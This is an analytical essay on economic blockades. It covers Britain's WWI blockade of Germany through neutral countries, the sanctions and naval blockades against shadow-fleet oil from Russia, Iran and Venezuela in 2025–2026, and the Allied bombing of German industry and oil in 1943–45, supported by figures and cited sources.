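$M$ is what the country imports in a year, $Q$ is its average yearly net imports before the war, and $a$ is an allowance for wartime disruption. Spring Rice gave the American government figures for Swedish lard. Sweden imported an average of 888 tons a year in 1911–13 and 9,318 tons in 1915. With no allowance, the presumed excess is 8,430 tons, or 90% of the total. With a generous allowance of 50%, the quota is 1,332 tons and the excess is still 7,986. At the 1915 rate of arrival, Sweden would have used up even this larger quota in less than eight weeks, and the navy could have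 treated every later cargo as suspect. (The figures are for total imports. Subtracting any lard that Sweden re-exported before the war would make the quota smaller.)

In the same figures, Sweden's lard imports from countries other than the United States rose slightly, from 250 tons to 289, so an importer could not have justified buying more American lard by claiming that the war had cut off Sweden's usual suppliers.

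For other goods this explanation was sometimes right. Critics of the government complained about American wheat shipments to Scandinavia, but their total included 23 million bushels for Spain, Portugal, Greece and other countries, several of which had lost their Black Sea supplies, according to a newspaper report on Papers Past. In January 1916 Lord Devonport protested that 1.5 million tons of iron ore had reached Rotterdam since the war began, presumably for Germany. The government replied that 5.5 million tons a year had arrived before the war, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand. At that rate almost 8 million tons would have arrived in the same seventeen months, so the trade had already fallen by about four fifths.

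Britain used import quotas as evidence in the prize court. If a neutral country had already imported more than it needed of a product known to be reaching Germany, the court could presume that further cargoes were for the enemy unless the owner proved otherwise. The Allies negotiated quotas with the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, and from 1916 the excess available for re-export gradually disappeared.

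### Food the neutrals grew themselves

A Dutch family could eat American bacon while a Dutch farmer sold his own pigs to Germany. Nobody had broken a promise, because the imported food had stayed in the country. The arithmetic is simple:

$$X=P+M-C$$

A country's food exports $X$ equal what it produces, $P$, plus what it imports, $M$, minus what it consumes, $C$. Suppose it produces 100 units, imports 40 and eats 110. It can send Germany 30 units of its own food while keeping every imported unit at home. An import quota of 20 would cut those exports to 10. But if high German prices then led people at home to eat 5 fewer units and sell those to Germany, exports would rise to 15.

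Large quantities of goods still reached Germany through neutral countries. Cundy says that Germany imported Dutch meat, potatoes, butter and eggs in 1915 at five times the pre-war rate. In the first half of 1916 the Netherlands sent it 5 million gold marks' worth of food a day, which Kramer thinks may have been 28.5% of all German imports by value. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that Germany would have lost the war early in 1916 without supplies from the neutrals.

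To close the route through neutral countries, the Allies had to limit what those countries sold to Germany as well as what they imported. France tried to buy Dutch meat at above the market price to keep it from Germany. Its war ministry had opposed such purchases earlier in the war, arguing that they diverted money from the front. By the autumn of 1916 Britain had persuaded the Dutch to accept limits on their food exports to Germany.

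The United States entered the war in April 1917, and from July it imposed an almost total embargo on trade with the Netherlands. Until then, Britain had been stopping American goods over American objections, but now the American government could refuse to let them leave port. In 1918 it also offered coal to the Dutch if they would stop all food exports to Germany, according to the US State Department's *The Taking Over of Dutch Ships*. Those exports fell to nothing that year. The Scandinavian countries also accepted severe restrictions, although Strøm found that the Allies never gained full control of their trade.

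Kramer's figures for total German imports, in gold marks, follow roughly the same course. Imports fell from 10.8 billion in 1913 to 5.9 billion in 1915, rose to 6.4 billion in 1916, and then fell to 4.2 billion in both 1917 and 1918. The blockade did not cause all of the decline. Germany was at war with many of its main suppliers, who would not have sold to it anyway, and it was exporting too little to pay for the imports it wanted. But the rise in 1916 suggests that the blockade was not yet tight, and the fall in 1917 came after the Allies had limited both the imports and the exports of the neutral countries.

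### Why it took so long

Britain depended on American supplies, so it could not ignore American protests. In September 1914 Robert Lansing, a senior lawyer at the State Department, drafted a severe note accusing Britain of an illegal blockade. President Woodrow Wilson had it replaced with a milder message. Lansing then suggested to Spring Rice that Britain should lengthen its list of absolute contraband and press neutral governments to ban re-exports. By late October the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was telling the cabinet that it need not fear a serious American objection.

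The protests continued. Britain answered that American exports to Scandinavia and the Netherlands had more than doubled, from $127 million in the first nine months of 1913 to $274 million in the same months of 1915. It also pointed out that the Union had stopped goods travelling through neutral ports during the American Civil War. These were good replies to the charge that Britain was ruining American trade, but they did not answer the complaint that British firms were taking some of that trade. In a note of November 1915, reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*, the United States observed that Britain was selling the same neutral countries far more cotton, cocoa, coffee and other goods than before.

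Some of those British goods went on to Germany. Walter Runciman at the Board of Trade and Reginald McKenna at the Home Office both believed in free trade, and the government had encouraged firms to carry on "business as usual". Cundy describes an understaffed licensing department and magistrates who approved export forms in advance or let applicants complete them in pencil, which allowed traders to change the destination afterwards. After the war Rear-Admiral Montagu Consett, who had been naval attaché in Scandinavia, argued that stopping this trade could have shortened the war by months or even years (Papers Past's *Admiral's Disclosure*). His evidence for the trade itself is stronger than his evidence that it prolonged the war, because he had seen the cargoes arriving but, as Cundy points out, knew little about the blockade's effects inside Germany.

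Grey's Foreign Office had reasons to be careful with the neutrals. Sweden sympathised with Germany and controlled an important winter route between Russia and its allies, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *European war notes* explained in 1916. In January of that year, Grey told Parliament that Britain could not take over the administration of neutral countries. The following month the government created a Ministry of Blockade under Lord Robert Cecil, which centralised the work but kept it under Foreign Office control.

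### Did Britain give up a faster plan?

Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain went to war with a much quicker method in mind. British firms dominated the banking, cables and shipping that world trade depended on. According to Lambert, the Admiralty planned to withhold these services and cause a controlled collapse of the world economy that would paralyse Germany. The government began this in August 1914 but abandoned it when ministers saw how much damage it would do to Britain and the neutrals. On this account, the blockade was a hasty and largely ineffective replacement.

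Kramer rejects the claim, saying that the evidence for it is sparse and that Lambert ignores most of the documents. Naval intelligence had been working on blockade plans since 1905. It expected heavy German losses "in the end", but thought the effect "would take time to produce". Kramer adds that people at the time agreed a blockade would be slow.

Kruizinga goes further in the other direction, claiming that British strategists had not discussed blockading Germany at all before the war. That is hard to believe, since Cundy cites a December 1908 Admiralty paper on how stopping imports through the North Sea would cripple the German economy. Britain had clearly considered economic pressure, but whether it had adopted a plan for a quick victory is disputed, and Kramer's argument on that question is more convincing.

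Even if the plan existed, it probably could not have worked for long. Cobb notes that several critics think it would have threatened Britain with collapse too, and that it was therefore abandoned by the end of August. Norman Angell had warned of the same danger before the war.

Lambert is more convincing when he blames the early failures on government departments that did not work together. Cundy agrees about the first eighteen months, but objects that Lambert's book stops in February 1916, just as the new ministry began to fix the problem. A better-organised government could have introduced quotas and licence checks in 1914 without causing a financial panic. It would still have needed the neutrals to sell Germany less of their own food, and the Allies had much more power to insist on that once the United States had joined them.

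## Enforcing an oil embargo at sea: shadow tankers and the blockade of Iran

During the First World War, Britain could stop neutral ships and send them to Kirkwall for a search, but sanctions alone give a government no such right. In peacetime, a merchant ship on the high seas is subject to the law of its flag state, and a foreign navy may board it only in a few cases, such as when it has no valid flag. American and European sanctions on oil from Iran, Venezuela and Russia therefore depended for years on deterring shipowners, insurers, banks and refiners, and the sellers found others willing to take the risk. In April 2026 the United States began a naval blockade of Iran, which allows a comparison of sanctions and a blockade against the same exporter.

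### How the oil reaches a buyer

Oil under sanctions travels in a shadow fleet of mostly old tankers with hidden owners, doubtful flags or doubtful insurance. Shipbrokers at BRS counted 262 sales of tankers over 15 years old in the first ten months of 2025, and 130 of those ships were under sanctions, according to S&P Global. Many shadow tankers came from the countries imposing the sanctions. *The race to sanction Russia's growing shadow fleet* (Brooks and Harris, 2025) found that over 40% of the ships newly added to Russia's fleet came from sellers in the European Union, especially Greece.

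A shadow tanker's owner on paper is usually a shell company, which registers the ship in a country that makes few checks or claims a flag it has no right to use. If a government puts the ship on a sanctions list, the real owner can change the ship's name, shell company and flag. VesselTracker (2025) reported that 80% of the ships listed in 2025 had changed flag, and that the average time they took to do so had fallen from 267 days in 2018 to 64 days.

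Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. A crew can switch off the signal while loading, send a false position or use another ship's identity. VesselTracker counted 46 cases of tankers using the registration numbers of ships sent for scrap.

On the way, often in open water off Malaysia, the tanker may pump its cargo into a second ship that has never visited the sanctioned country. New papers can then list the oil as Malaysian. Malaysia's transport minister said in 2026 that his government could not police transfers beyond its waters (FleetLeaks, *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace*, 2026). Finally, a refinery has to take the oil. Iran's best customers were small independent Chinese refineries, known as teapots, which do little business in dollars and have little to fear from American penalties.

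*How Iran, China, and Russia Use the Shadow Fleet* (Joja, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that crude under sanctions occupied 18% of the world's tanker capacity but made up only 6–7% of crude flows. This is partly because some of the world's crude travels by pipeline, but detours, waiting and transfers at sea also keep tankers with sanctioned cargoes busy for longer.

### Iran, Venezuela and Russia

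Russia is by far the largest of the three exporters, and Venezuela is the smallest. The KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) put Russia's seaborne exports of crude and refined products at 6.0 million barrels a day in June 2026. Tankers on the EU's sanctions list carried 48% of these exports. That was 89% of what the shadow fleet carried, so the whole fleet carried about 54% of the exports. Iran sold mostly to China, which received 1.3 million barrels of Iranian crude a day in the first twenty days of February 2025, according to estimates by the cargo-tracking firm Vortexa in Invezz's *How China’s sanctioned oil imports are rebounding despite global pressure* (2025).

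| | Russia | Iran | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal measure | Price cap, and sanctions on ships and companies | American sanctions on oil sales | American sanctions on oil sales |
| Main buyers | China and India | China | China |
| Use of force at sea | Seizures of individual tankers | Naval blockade from April 2026 | "Blockade" of tankers under sanctions from December 2025 |

A campaign can reduce the target's income even when it stops no oil, because the sellers compete for the same few buyers, who can demand a discount. At the end of 2025, Russia's main export crude, Urals, sold for $33–34 a barrel at its western ports (The Odessa Journal, citing the price agency Argus), while Brent, the international benchmark, cost a little over $60. The Atlantic Council's *Energy Sanctions Dashboard* (2026) calculated that discounts saved China up to $28.8 million a day at their 2025 peak.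 On the rough assumption that China was buying three million discounted barrels a day, it saved just under $10 on each.

### A price cap instead of a ban

In Russia's case, Western governments deliberately tried to take that money. They worried that removing millions of barrels a day from the market would push up the price, hurt their own voters and leave Russia earning nearly as much from less oil. In December 2022 the G7 countries and their partners therefore let their companies ship, insure and finance Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. They expected Russia to keep selling, because $60 was still more than a barrel cost to produce.

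Some Russian officials promised to stop exports rather than cooperate. Russia kept producing anyway, as Brookings' *Increase pressure or silently acquiesce* points out. But it didn't have to accept the cap on oil that travelled without Western help. It earns more by using a shadow tanker if

$$P-d-k>C$$

where $P$ is the world price, $d$ the discount buyers demand, $k$ the extra cost per barrel of using the shadow fleet, and $C$ the cap. Suppose the world price is $70, the discount $10 and the extra cost $5. A shadow tanker then brings in $55, so Russia does better to accept a cap of $60. If the cap falls to $44, Russia does better to use the shadow tanker. Lowering the cap therefore works only if the denying side also makes the shadow fleet more expensive to use, or if Russia does not have enough tankers.

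The EU and Britain lowered their price cap on Russian crude to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025, and the EU decided to adjust it automatically from then on (Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade*). By the end of the year Urals crude cost less than the cap, so the cap no longer affected its price. Oil prices rose sharply after war broke out with Iran in February 2026. In July the EU suspended the automatic adjustment, which would have raised the cap, and froze it at $44 until July 2027.

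By mid-September Urals crude cost about $110 a barrel, according to the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026). On 19 and 20 September, eleven tankers able to carry about 10 million barrels passed through the English Channel towards Asia. If they were full, their cargo was worth $1.1 billion at the market price and $440 million at the price cap, a difference of $660 million that would pay for many old ships and expensive insurance.

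Russian crude has mostly traded above the price cap, which the Baird Maritime opinion column *West hits "peak sanctions" on Russia's energy sector* treats as evidence of failure. The prices do show that Russia escaped the cap on much of its oil, but doing so also cost money. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell 24% in 2025, although lower world prices explain part of that.

Some European politicians want to replace the price cap on Russian oil with a ban on all maritime services for it. Ben Harris, an economist who has studied the shadow fleet, argued against this in *The one problem with Russia's shadow fleet Europe still hasn't addressed* (2026). He argued that a ban would enlarge the shadow fleet because Russia would have no reason to use Western ships at any price.

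### Listing ships one by one

Governments put shadow tankers on sanctions lists to make them more expensive to use. American companies can't deal with a ship on the American list, and a foreign port, bank or refinery that does business with it risks losing access to the American financial system. These penalties on foreigners are called secondary sanctions. The EU and Britain bar ships on their own lists from their ports and services, but they have no equivalent penalty for a Chinese port that lets one in.

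The American threat worked well at first. gCaptain's *Sanctioned Russian Tankers Mostly Sit Idle Months After Designations* described 18 tankers from one company, Hennesea, that had apparently carried nothing since the United States listed most of them in January 2024. *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia* (Brooks and Harris, August 2025) still found American listings much more effective than European ones. The following May, a study by the KSE Institute (2026) also found American listings more effective. They sharply reduced the oil a ship carried and lengthened its voyages. EU listings also reduced volumes, but the ships kept to similar routes because China and India still admitted them.

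The United States then left most of the listing of tankers to Europe. According to *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* (Brooks and Harris, 2026), the US had listed 216 Russian shadow tankers when President Biden left office in January 2025 and added none in the next year and a half. By July 2026 the EU's list had grown from 75 to 671 and Britain's from 110 to 621. Yet the shadow fleet carried 24.9% more oil in June 2026 than a year earlier. EU-listed ships carried 89% of its cargo, but this is weaker evidence that listing fails, because the EU had by then listed most of the active ships. Nobody knows how much Russia would have shipped without the European lists, and high prices gave it a strong incentive to ship more. RBC-Ukraine's *How sanctions are sinking Russia's shadow fleet* (2026), citing The Economist, reported in January that the fleet was becoming steadily more expensive to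 run.

Fear of American penalties has also weakened. Vortexa's *Special Sanctions Report* (2026) found that 20–35% of the tankers sanctioned in 2025 were loading or transferring oil again within a month. By September 2026, Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* had warned that secondary sanctions were becoming less effective because the United States was not enforcing them. When a refinery takes oil from a sanctioned ship without penalty, its competitors have a reason to do the same.

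The war with Iran made enforcement harder still. To hold down oil prices, the United States issued waivers for Russian oil already at sea, and the Atlantic Council says Russia supplied about 300 million barrels to the market between then and May. In October the United States allowed the sale of sanctioned tankers so that they could return to ordinary trade. An analyst quoted in FleetLeaks' *US Lifting Sanctions on 'Dark Fleet' Not Expected to Solve Tanker Crisis* (2026) expected little relief from this, because most of those ships were already carrying oil for Russia, Iran or others.

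A denying side could look for a narrower target than hundreds of replaceable ships. *The Melting Arctic Lifeline for Russia's Shadow Fleet* (Jensen, 2026) estimates that two floating storage vessels have handled 53% of Russia's seaborne Arctic crude exports since February 2022. These vessels may be a bottleneck, but a planner would need to know how soon Russia could convert another tanker to replace one. Brooks and Harris also suggest holding countries such as Panama, Liberia and Barbados responsible for the ships they register, and estimate that strict enforcement could cut Russia's revenue from its Baltic ports by 14%.

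### From lists to boarding parties

In December 2025 the United States began using force against tankers under sanctions. It declared a "blockade" of those travelling to and from Venezuela, and by late February it had seized at least ten. In January, American forces with British support detained one of them, the Marinera, in the North Atlantic while it was flying the Russian flag, according to Kharon. The French navy detained another tanker, the Grinch, in the Mediterranean soon afterwards. India, which buys Russian oil, seized three tankers that the United States had sanctioned for carrying Iranian oil.

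Joja thought the American seizures had sent a warning but achieved little else. The ten ships seized were less than 1% of the 1,423 tankers that VesselTracker had counted in Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan trade, and each seizure took a lot of naval effort. But American pressure, which included military intervention in Venezuela, temporarily removed Venezuelan oil from the market. Watching the approaches to one country's ports is far easier than hunting its tankers around the world.

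European governments could not blockade Russia without risking war, so they looked for ships they could board legally. They detained more than a dozen tankers in EU waters in 2025 and 2026 (PISM's *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*). On 14 June 2026, Royal Marines and British police officers seized the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel. It was purportedly registered in Cameroon, but the British authorities decided it had no legitimate flag, and prosecutors charged the captain with breaking British sanctions.

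Russia responded by registering the tankers under its own flag. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data company, counted 86 shadow tankers that joined the Russian register between the start of July and early October. In September the tracking firm Windward reported that no falsely flagged tanker had loaded Russian oil for two months (FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026)). European navies that stop these tankers on the high seas now have to interfere with Russian vessels, and perhaps face the warships that sometimes escort them.

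The seizures therefore changed how Russia shipped its oil more than how much it shipped. But Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from these ageing ships, as RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* explains. If a tanker under the Russian flag spills oil in the Baltic, Russia will find it much harder to deny responsibility.

### Putting warships in front of Iran's ports

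The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and fighting soon disrupted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. It lifted the blockade on 18 June after signing a preliminary agreement with Iran. The agreement collapsed, and the United States resumed the blockade on 14 July.

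In *Q&A on Blockade 2.0* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks, who had urged the American government to resume the blockade, explained how it was supposed to work. Iran pays for imports with the money it earns from oil and gas, so losing those exports should soon cause shortages and inflation. Iranians who expect this will move their savings abroad, which makes the currency fall even sooner. When Iran has nowhere left to store its oil, it has to shut down wells.

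The effect on crude exports was far greater than anything sanctions had achieved:

| Period | Iranian crude exports |
|---|---|
| 1–20 February 2025, under sanctions alone | 1.3 million barrels a day arriving in China |
| 18 June to 14 July 2026, between the blockades | About 80 million barrels in total, or 3.1 million a day |
| Mid-July to mid-September 2026 | None past the American warships |
| September and October 2026 | None loaded onto tankers |
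| Early November 2026 | 200,000–300,000 barrels a day through Iraq |

The figure for mid-July to mid-September comes from TankerTrackers, which follows ships by satellite (Hilotin, in *Iran oil exports 'near zero' as US blockade reshapes Gulf trade*). The last two figures come from Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026). September was the first month since the war began in which Iran loaded no crude. In August it had apparently still been filling tankers that could not leave, and by early November at least 54 loaded ships were idling along its coast. By mid-October its main terminals had been empty for weeks (Bloomberg's *Iran’s Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites* (2026)).

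The blockade succeeded where sanctions lists had failed because it didn't depend on buyers' compliance. It could stop oil from reaching even the teapot refineries in Shandong that may ignore the US Treasury. The navy also had to watch only one line, between the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea, instead of inspecting 1,400 tankers. Sanctions may have helped, since the Treasury listed a large Chinese refinery and about 40 shipping companies and vessels in April and added more names through the summer. But Iran had been exporting over a million barrels a day under sanctions for some time, so most of the effect came from the blockade.

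Oil storage mattered less than Brooks expected. By September, TankerTrackers had found no large build-up of unsold crude, because Iran had cut production to roughly what it used at home.

During the 26 days without a blockade, Iran exported oil more than twice as fast as it had before the war by emptying its storage tanks. At an assumed $80 a barrel, 80 million barrels would bring in $6.4 billion, enough to pay for nearly two months of imports at Iran's rate of buying at the time. Tankers already on their way to China kept delivering after 14 July, so oil revenue continued after loading stopped.

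### What still gets through

Smaller cargoes have evaded the blockade more successfully than crude, which needs large tankers that are easy to see. In late August 2026 the tanker Sogl loaded about 500,000 barrels of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), used mainly for cooking and heating, at an Iranian port. It passed the blockade on 1 September, refuelled off Malaysia and unloaded in China (FleetLeaks, *Sanctioned Iranian Tanker Evades US Blockade, Delivers LPG to China*, 2026). By early November the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran had counted about 11 such gas tankers. Dalatey and Saul reported that Iran was hiding gas and jet fuel shipments among the many ship-to-ship transfers that other Gulf producers were making off Oman (*Exclusive-Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows*, 2026).

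On 1 December the Wall Street Journal published a larger count, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea*. Using data from the tracking firm Kpler, it found that Iran had exported more than 180 cargoes of gas, refined products, bitumen and petrochemicals during the blockade, worth about $1 billion. Over a third went to the United Arab Emirates, a short trip that need not cross the American line. The average cargo was worth only about $5.6 million. A supertanker's cargo of two million barrels of crude would be worth $200 million at $100 a barrel, so five of them would have earned as much as all 180 cargoes.

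The oil that leaves through Iraq is probably worth more. At $80 a barrel, 200,000–300,000 barrels a day would bring in $480–720 million a month before costs. That volume is 15–23% of what China was receiving in February 2025. So the blockade has stopped Iran's crude tankers almost completely, but not quite all of its oil. Some oil also crosses the Caspian Sea to Russia. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 21% more active Iranian and Russian ships on the Caspian in August 2026 than a year earlier.

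US Central Command, which runs the blockade, says it has prevented $33 billion of oil exports. Even if that figure covers both blockades, which together had lasted about 206 days by 1 December, Iran would have needed to sell 1.3 million barrels a day at an average of $123 a barrel to earn that much. Either the command assumes larger exports or its figure is too high.

### The cost of going over land

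More than 80% of Iran's trade by weight used to pass through its southern ports. *Iran's economy faces another blockade* (Ma, 2026) reports that traders tried to move it by road and rail through Turkey, Iraq, Pakistan, Afghanistan and Turkmenistan. Trade with Turkey rose 19% in the first half of 2026, but 3,700 trucks were stuck at one Turkish crossing, some drivers waited more than three weeks, and food rotted in the queues. In the five months to 22 August, Iran's imports fell 26% from a year earlier to $17 billion, and its non-oil exports fell 28% to $15 billion. By September inflation had reached 90%, and petrol was short because Iran cannot refine enough of its own oil.

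The blockade did not cause all of this, because it was in force for only about two thirds of those five months and the war had disrupted trade before the blockade began. But Brooks reports that during the first blockade, Taiwan's exports to Iran fell much more sharply than its exports to Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates, which the fighting in the Gulf also affected.

The head of the Iran-China chamber of commerce, Majidreza Hariri, estimated in August what rerouting would cost. Moving a container between Iran and China costs about $3,000 by sea and $12,000 over land, and about two million containers a year normally pass through the southern ports:

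$$2{,}000{,}000\times(\$12{,}000-\$3{,}000)=\$18\text{ billion a year}$$

The $18 billion is about a sixth of Iran's non-oil trade at the previous year's rate. This figure assumes that every container is going to or from China and still makes the trip. In practice, traders will give up on cheap goods first, because an extra $9,000 adds 60% to the cost of a $15,000 container of tiles but only 3% to that of a $300,000 container of electronics. If the roads and railways had unlimited room, Iran could therefore lose at most $18 billion on this trade, since no one has to pay $9,000 to avoid a smaller loss.

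But overland capacity is limited. Two million containers a year is about 5,500 a day, so the 3,700 trucks stranded at the Turkish border would carry less than one day of the old sea traffic. Some goods can't move at all, even though they are worth far more than the extra freight cost, so the real loss could be higher than Hariri's estimate. The loss also grows if a missing container holds a part that a factory can't run without.

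### Who can wait longer?

Brooks thinks Tehran has to give way. He credits the first blockade with much of the progress towards the June agreement and says the United States lifted it just as it was having its greatest effect. He calls it defeatist to assume that the Iranian government can ignore its people's suffering. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has expressed anxiety about the economy. On 6 November the oil consultant Fereidun Fesharaki predicted that "by the end of November, they will be starving", because no money would be coming in.

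Other experts, cited by Ma, expect a repressive government to put up with hardship for longer than American voters will put up with expensive petrol. Oil reached a six-month high in October, and the Republicans then lost badly in the midterm elections. Fesharaki expected Iran to run out of money within weeks, but he did not expect it to make a deal. He thought the election result had made Iran's leaders see President Trump as weak. He said they were making demands the White House could not accept, and that the two sides were further from a settlement than before the June agreement.

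November ended without any reported surrender. Fesharaki's forecast was too strong even by his own account, because he also said that oil was still leaving through Iraq. Iran also has income from non-oil exports, which customs figures put at $3 billion a month in the spring and summer, against imports of $3.4 billion. Some of those exports, such as petrochemicals, also go by sea and have probably fallen since, but Iran can still pay for some imports without selling crude. Brooks is right that the damage is severe, though 90% inflation is well short of the hyperinflation he described. The second blockade has already lasted more than twice as long as the first and had not produced major concessions by early November, which is a reason to doubt that economic pressure alone explains the June agreement.

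The embargo also has a drawback for the United States, because higher oil prices help Russia. At June 2026 volumes, every $10 increase in the price of oil is worth about $60 million a day to Russia. A $17 increase would give Russia as much as Iran loses when it can't sell 1.3 million barrels a day at $80. The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz has probably raised prices more than the loss of Iranian crude has, but a government trying to put economic pressure on both countries has to weigh Russia's gain against Iran's loss.

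Iran may challenge the blockade rather than wait for prices to change American minds. *Debate rages in Iran over whether to push tankers through US blockade* (Vujanovic, 2026) reported on 25 November that Iran's economic troubles had led some Iranians to propose sending tankers through the blockade to China. If the tankers sail, the American navy will have to use force against them or let them pass, and either choice could hurt the United States more than stopping a single gas tanker.

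## Striking faster than the target can rebuild: Germany, 1943–1945

German industry used the pauses in Allied bombing to rebuild, much as Iran used the 26 days between the two American blockades to sell about 80 million barrels of oil. German war production rose about threefold between early 1941 and the summer of 1944, even though the bombing grew much heavier every year. The Allies started to get ahead of the repairs in May 1944, when they had enough aircraft to bomb a plant again before its repair crews had finished.

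### How far to trust the production figures

The threefold rise comes from an index compiled by the German statistician Rolf Wagenführ. Harrison and Voth warn that its purpose was to make Speer look good. It hid the contribution of occupied Europe and emphasised expensive weapons, while the quality of output was falling. They still think much of the rise was real. The rise also started from a low base. In September 1941 Hitler was so sure he had beaten the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey.

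The aircraft figures are especially hard to believe. Germany reportedly took delivery of 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, yet its air generals said they had only 80 operational planes to oppose the Normandy landings. *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, in the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, counts 26,000 missing fighters and suggests that officials invented them to reassure their superiors. The Survey found no clear answer, but thought the planes might also have been lost on the way to the front or grounded for lack of fuel and pilots.

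Even if the index was accurate, rising output would not prove that bombing had failed, because output might have risen faster without it. After the war, a British survey team compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. Between April 1943 and June 1944 output rose in both groups, but the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others. Their war production fell only 6% short, and the gap narrowed as Germany learned to shift the losses onto civilian industry. The comparison misses any harm that spread from bombed towns to the rest of the country, so the true loss may have been larger.

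### Moving the factories

In the summer of 1943 American bombers began attacking the plants that built German fighters. Monthly deliveries of the Messerschmitt 109 fell from 725 in July to 357 in December. Bomb damage caused only part of this drop. Bad weather also delayed test flights, and Germany was moving production from large plants to smaller sites. Harrison and Voth cite German estimates that this dispersal reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between that summer and early 1944.

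In late February 1944 the bombers returned with fighter escorts and dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft plants in a week. Most of the machine tools survived, as at Schweinfurt. Germany then moved responsibility for aircraft production from the air force to Speer's ministry. A new Fighter Staff split the work into small units, cut the number of models, brought idle machinery into use and drew on stocks of parts. If the figures are right, deliveries of single-engined fighters rose from 1,016 in February to 2,177 in June and 3,031 in September.

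In the twelve months to November 1944 Germany moved 4,100 factories of all kinds, which took more than 70% of its available building materials. House-building had stopped, although by the end of the war bombing had destroyed two fifths of urban housing in western Germany. The moves made the factories harder to bomb, but also less efficient and more dependent on the railways, because they were now far from their suppliers and had to keep larger stocks in case a train did not arrive.

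Some industries had too few plants to recover this way. Three companies, for example, made most of Germany's lorries. A single raid on 6 August 1944 knocked out the Opel works at Brandenburg, which never recovered, and attacks in September and October did the same to Daimler-Benz. By December lorry output had fallen to about 35% of its average for the first half of the year.

### The cost of air defence

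The production index also doesn't show how much production and labour Germany devoted to air defence and bomb repair. Anti-aircraft guns in the Ruhr counted as war production, although they could not be used against Soviet tanks. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft Germany built after 1941 were fighters, compared with a quarter of the much smaller number it built in 1939 and 1940. Harrison and Voth, drawing on Phillips O'Brien, report that from 1942 Germany had more fighters in the west and over its own territory than on the eastern front. Speer recalled that in 1944 air defence took between a fifth and a half of the output of guns, heavy ammunition, and optical and electronic equipment. Between 1 and 1.5 million people worked on air-raid precautions and bomb repair.

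In early 1944 the American escort fighters were ordered to seek out German fighters and attack them at every opportunity. Until then, their main duty had been to protect the bombers. The Americans claimed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of the year. About 30% of German fighter pilots were dying each month in 1944. At that rate, about one in eight would survive six months. Their replacements had too little training.

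Many aircraft never reached a battle. Harrison quotes an American report on one factory that produced 1,000 planes, all but 92 of which were destroyed on the airfield after delivery. In the later months of the war, up to a quarter of production was lost on delivery flights. O'Brien concludes that by 1944 Germany and Japan could get only a minority of their war-making potential into battle.

The Allies suffered heavy losses in doing this. Each side lost around 40,000 aircraft, and the Allied planes were more expensive and carried more men. The economist Jurgen Brauer and the historian Hubert van Tuyll object that if the Allies had wanted to wear down the German air force, they would have built fewer bombers and more long-range fighters. Harrison considers this fair but notes that drawing German forces away from the east was an explicit aim of the bombing in 1942 and 1943. Fighters alone might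 also have met few opponents. In the spring of 1944 the Germans did not contest raids on railways in France, but General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, argued that they would have to fight if he attacked their oil.

### Fuel runs short

Germany's oil output had risen from 4.3 million tons in 1940 to 7.1 million in 1943, according to a post-war interrogation of the oil executive Heinrich Bütefisch by BIOS, a British intelligence body. Nearly all the aviation petrol came from 13 synthetic plants that made fuel from coal. General Dwight Eisenhower, who was preparing to invade France, wanted the bombers to concentrate on railways but allowed Spaatz two days of good weather to try bombing oil targets. On 12 May 1944, 649 bombers attacked five synthetic plants, and on 28 May, 410 attacked seven.

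Speer told Hitler that their one hope was that the Allied air staff was as scatterbrained as their own. But on 8 June, two days after the Normandy landings, Spaatz made oil the top priority for strategic bombing, and it stayed the top priority until the air war ended. The monthly figures below come from the Survey and Parramore's *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* (2012).

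| Thousand tons a month | All finished oil products | Synthetic plants | Aviation petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 810 | 316 | 175 |
| May | 734 | – | – |
| June | 511 | 107 | 53 |
| July | 438 | – | 30 |
| August | 345 | – | – |
| September | 281 | 17 | 5 |
| October | 316 | – | – |
| November | 337 | – | – |
| December | 303 | – | – |
| January 1945 | – | – | 11 |

(The April figure for synthetic plants is their average before the attacks. The April total is worked out from Parramore's statement that August output was 42.6% of it.)

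The Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* puts the fall in German oil production by September at more than 90%. That figure is right for synthetic fuel and aviation petrol, but total oil output fell by about two thirds.

From May 1944 Germany used more fuel than it produced, and within six months it had practically exhausted its stocks. In August factories cut the running-in time for new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. New pilots went into combat with only 40 to 45 hours of flying. In early 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks against a Soviet bridgehead on the Vistula, but the tanks had no petrol, so the Soviet army overran them.

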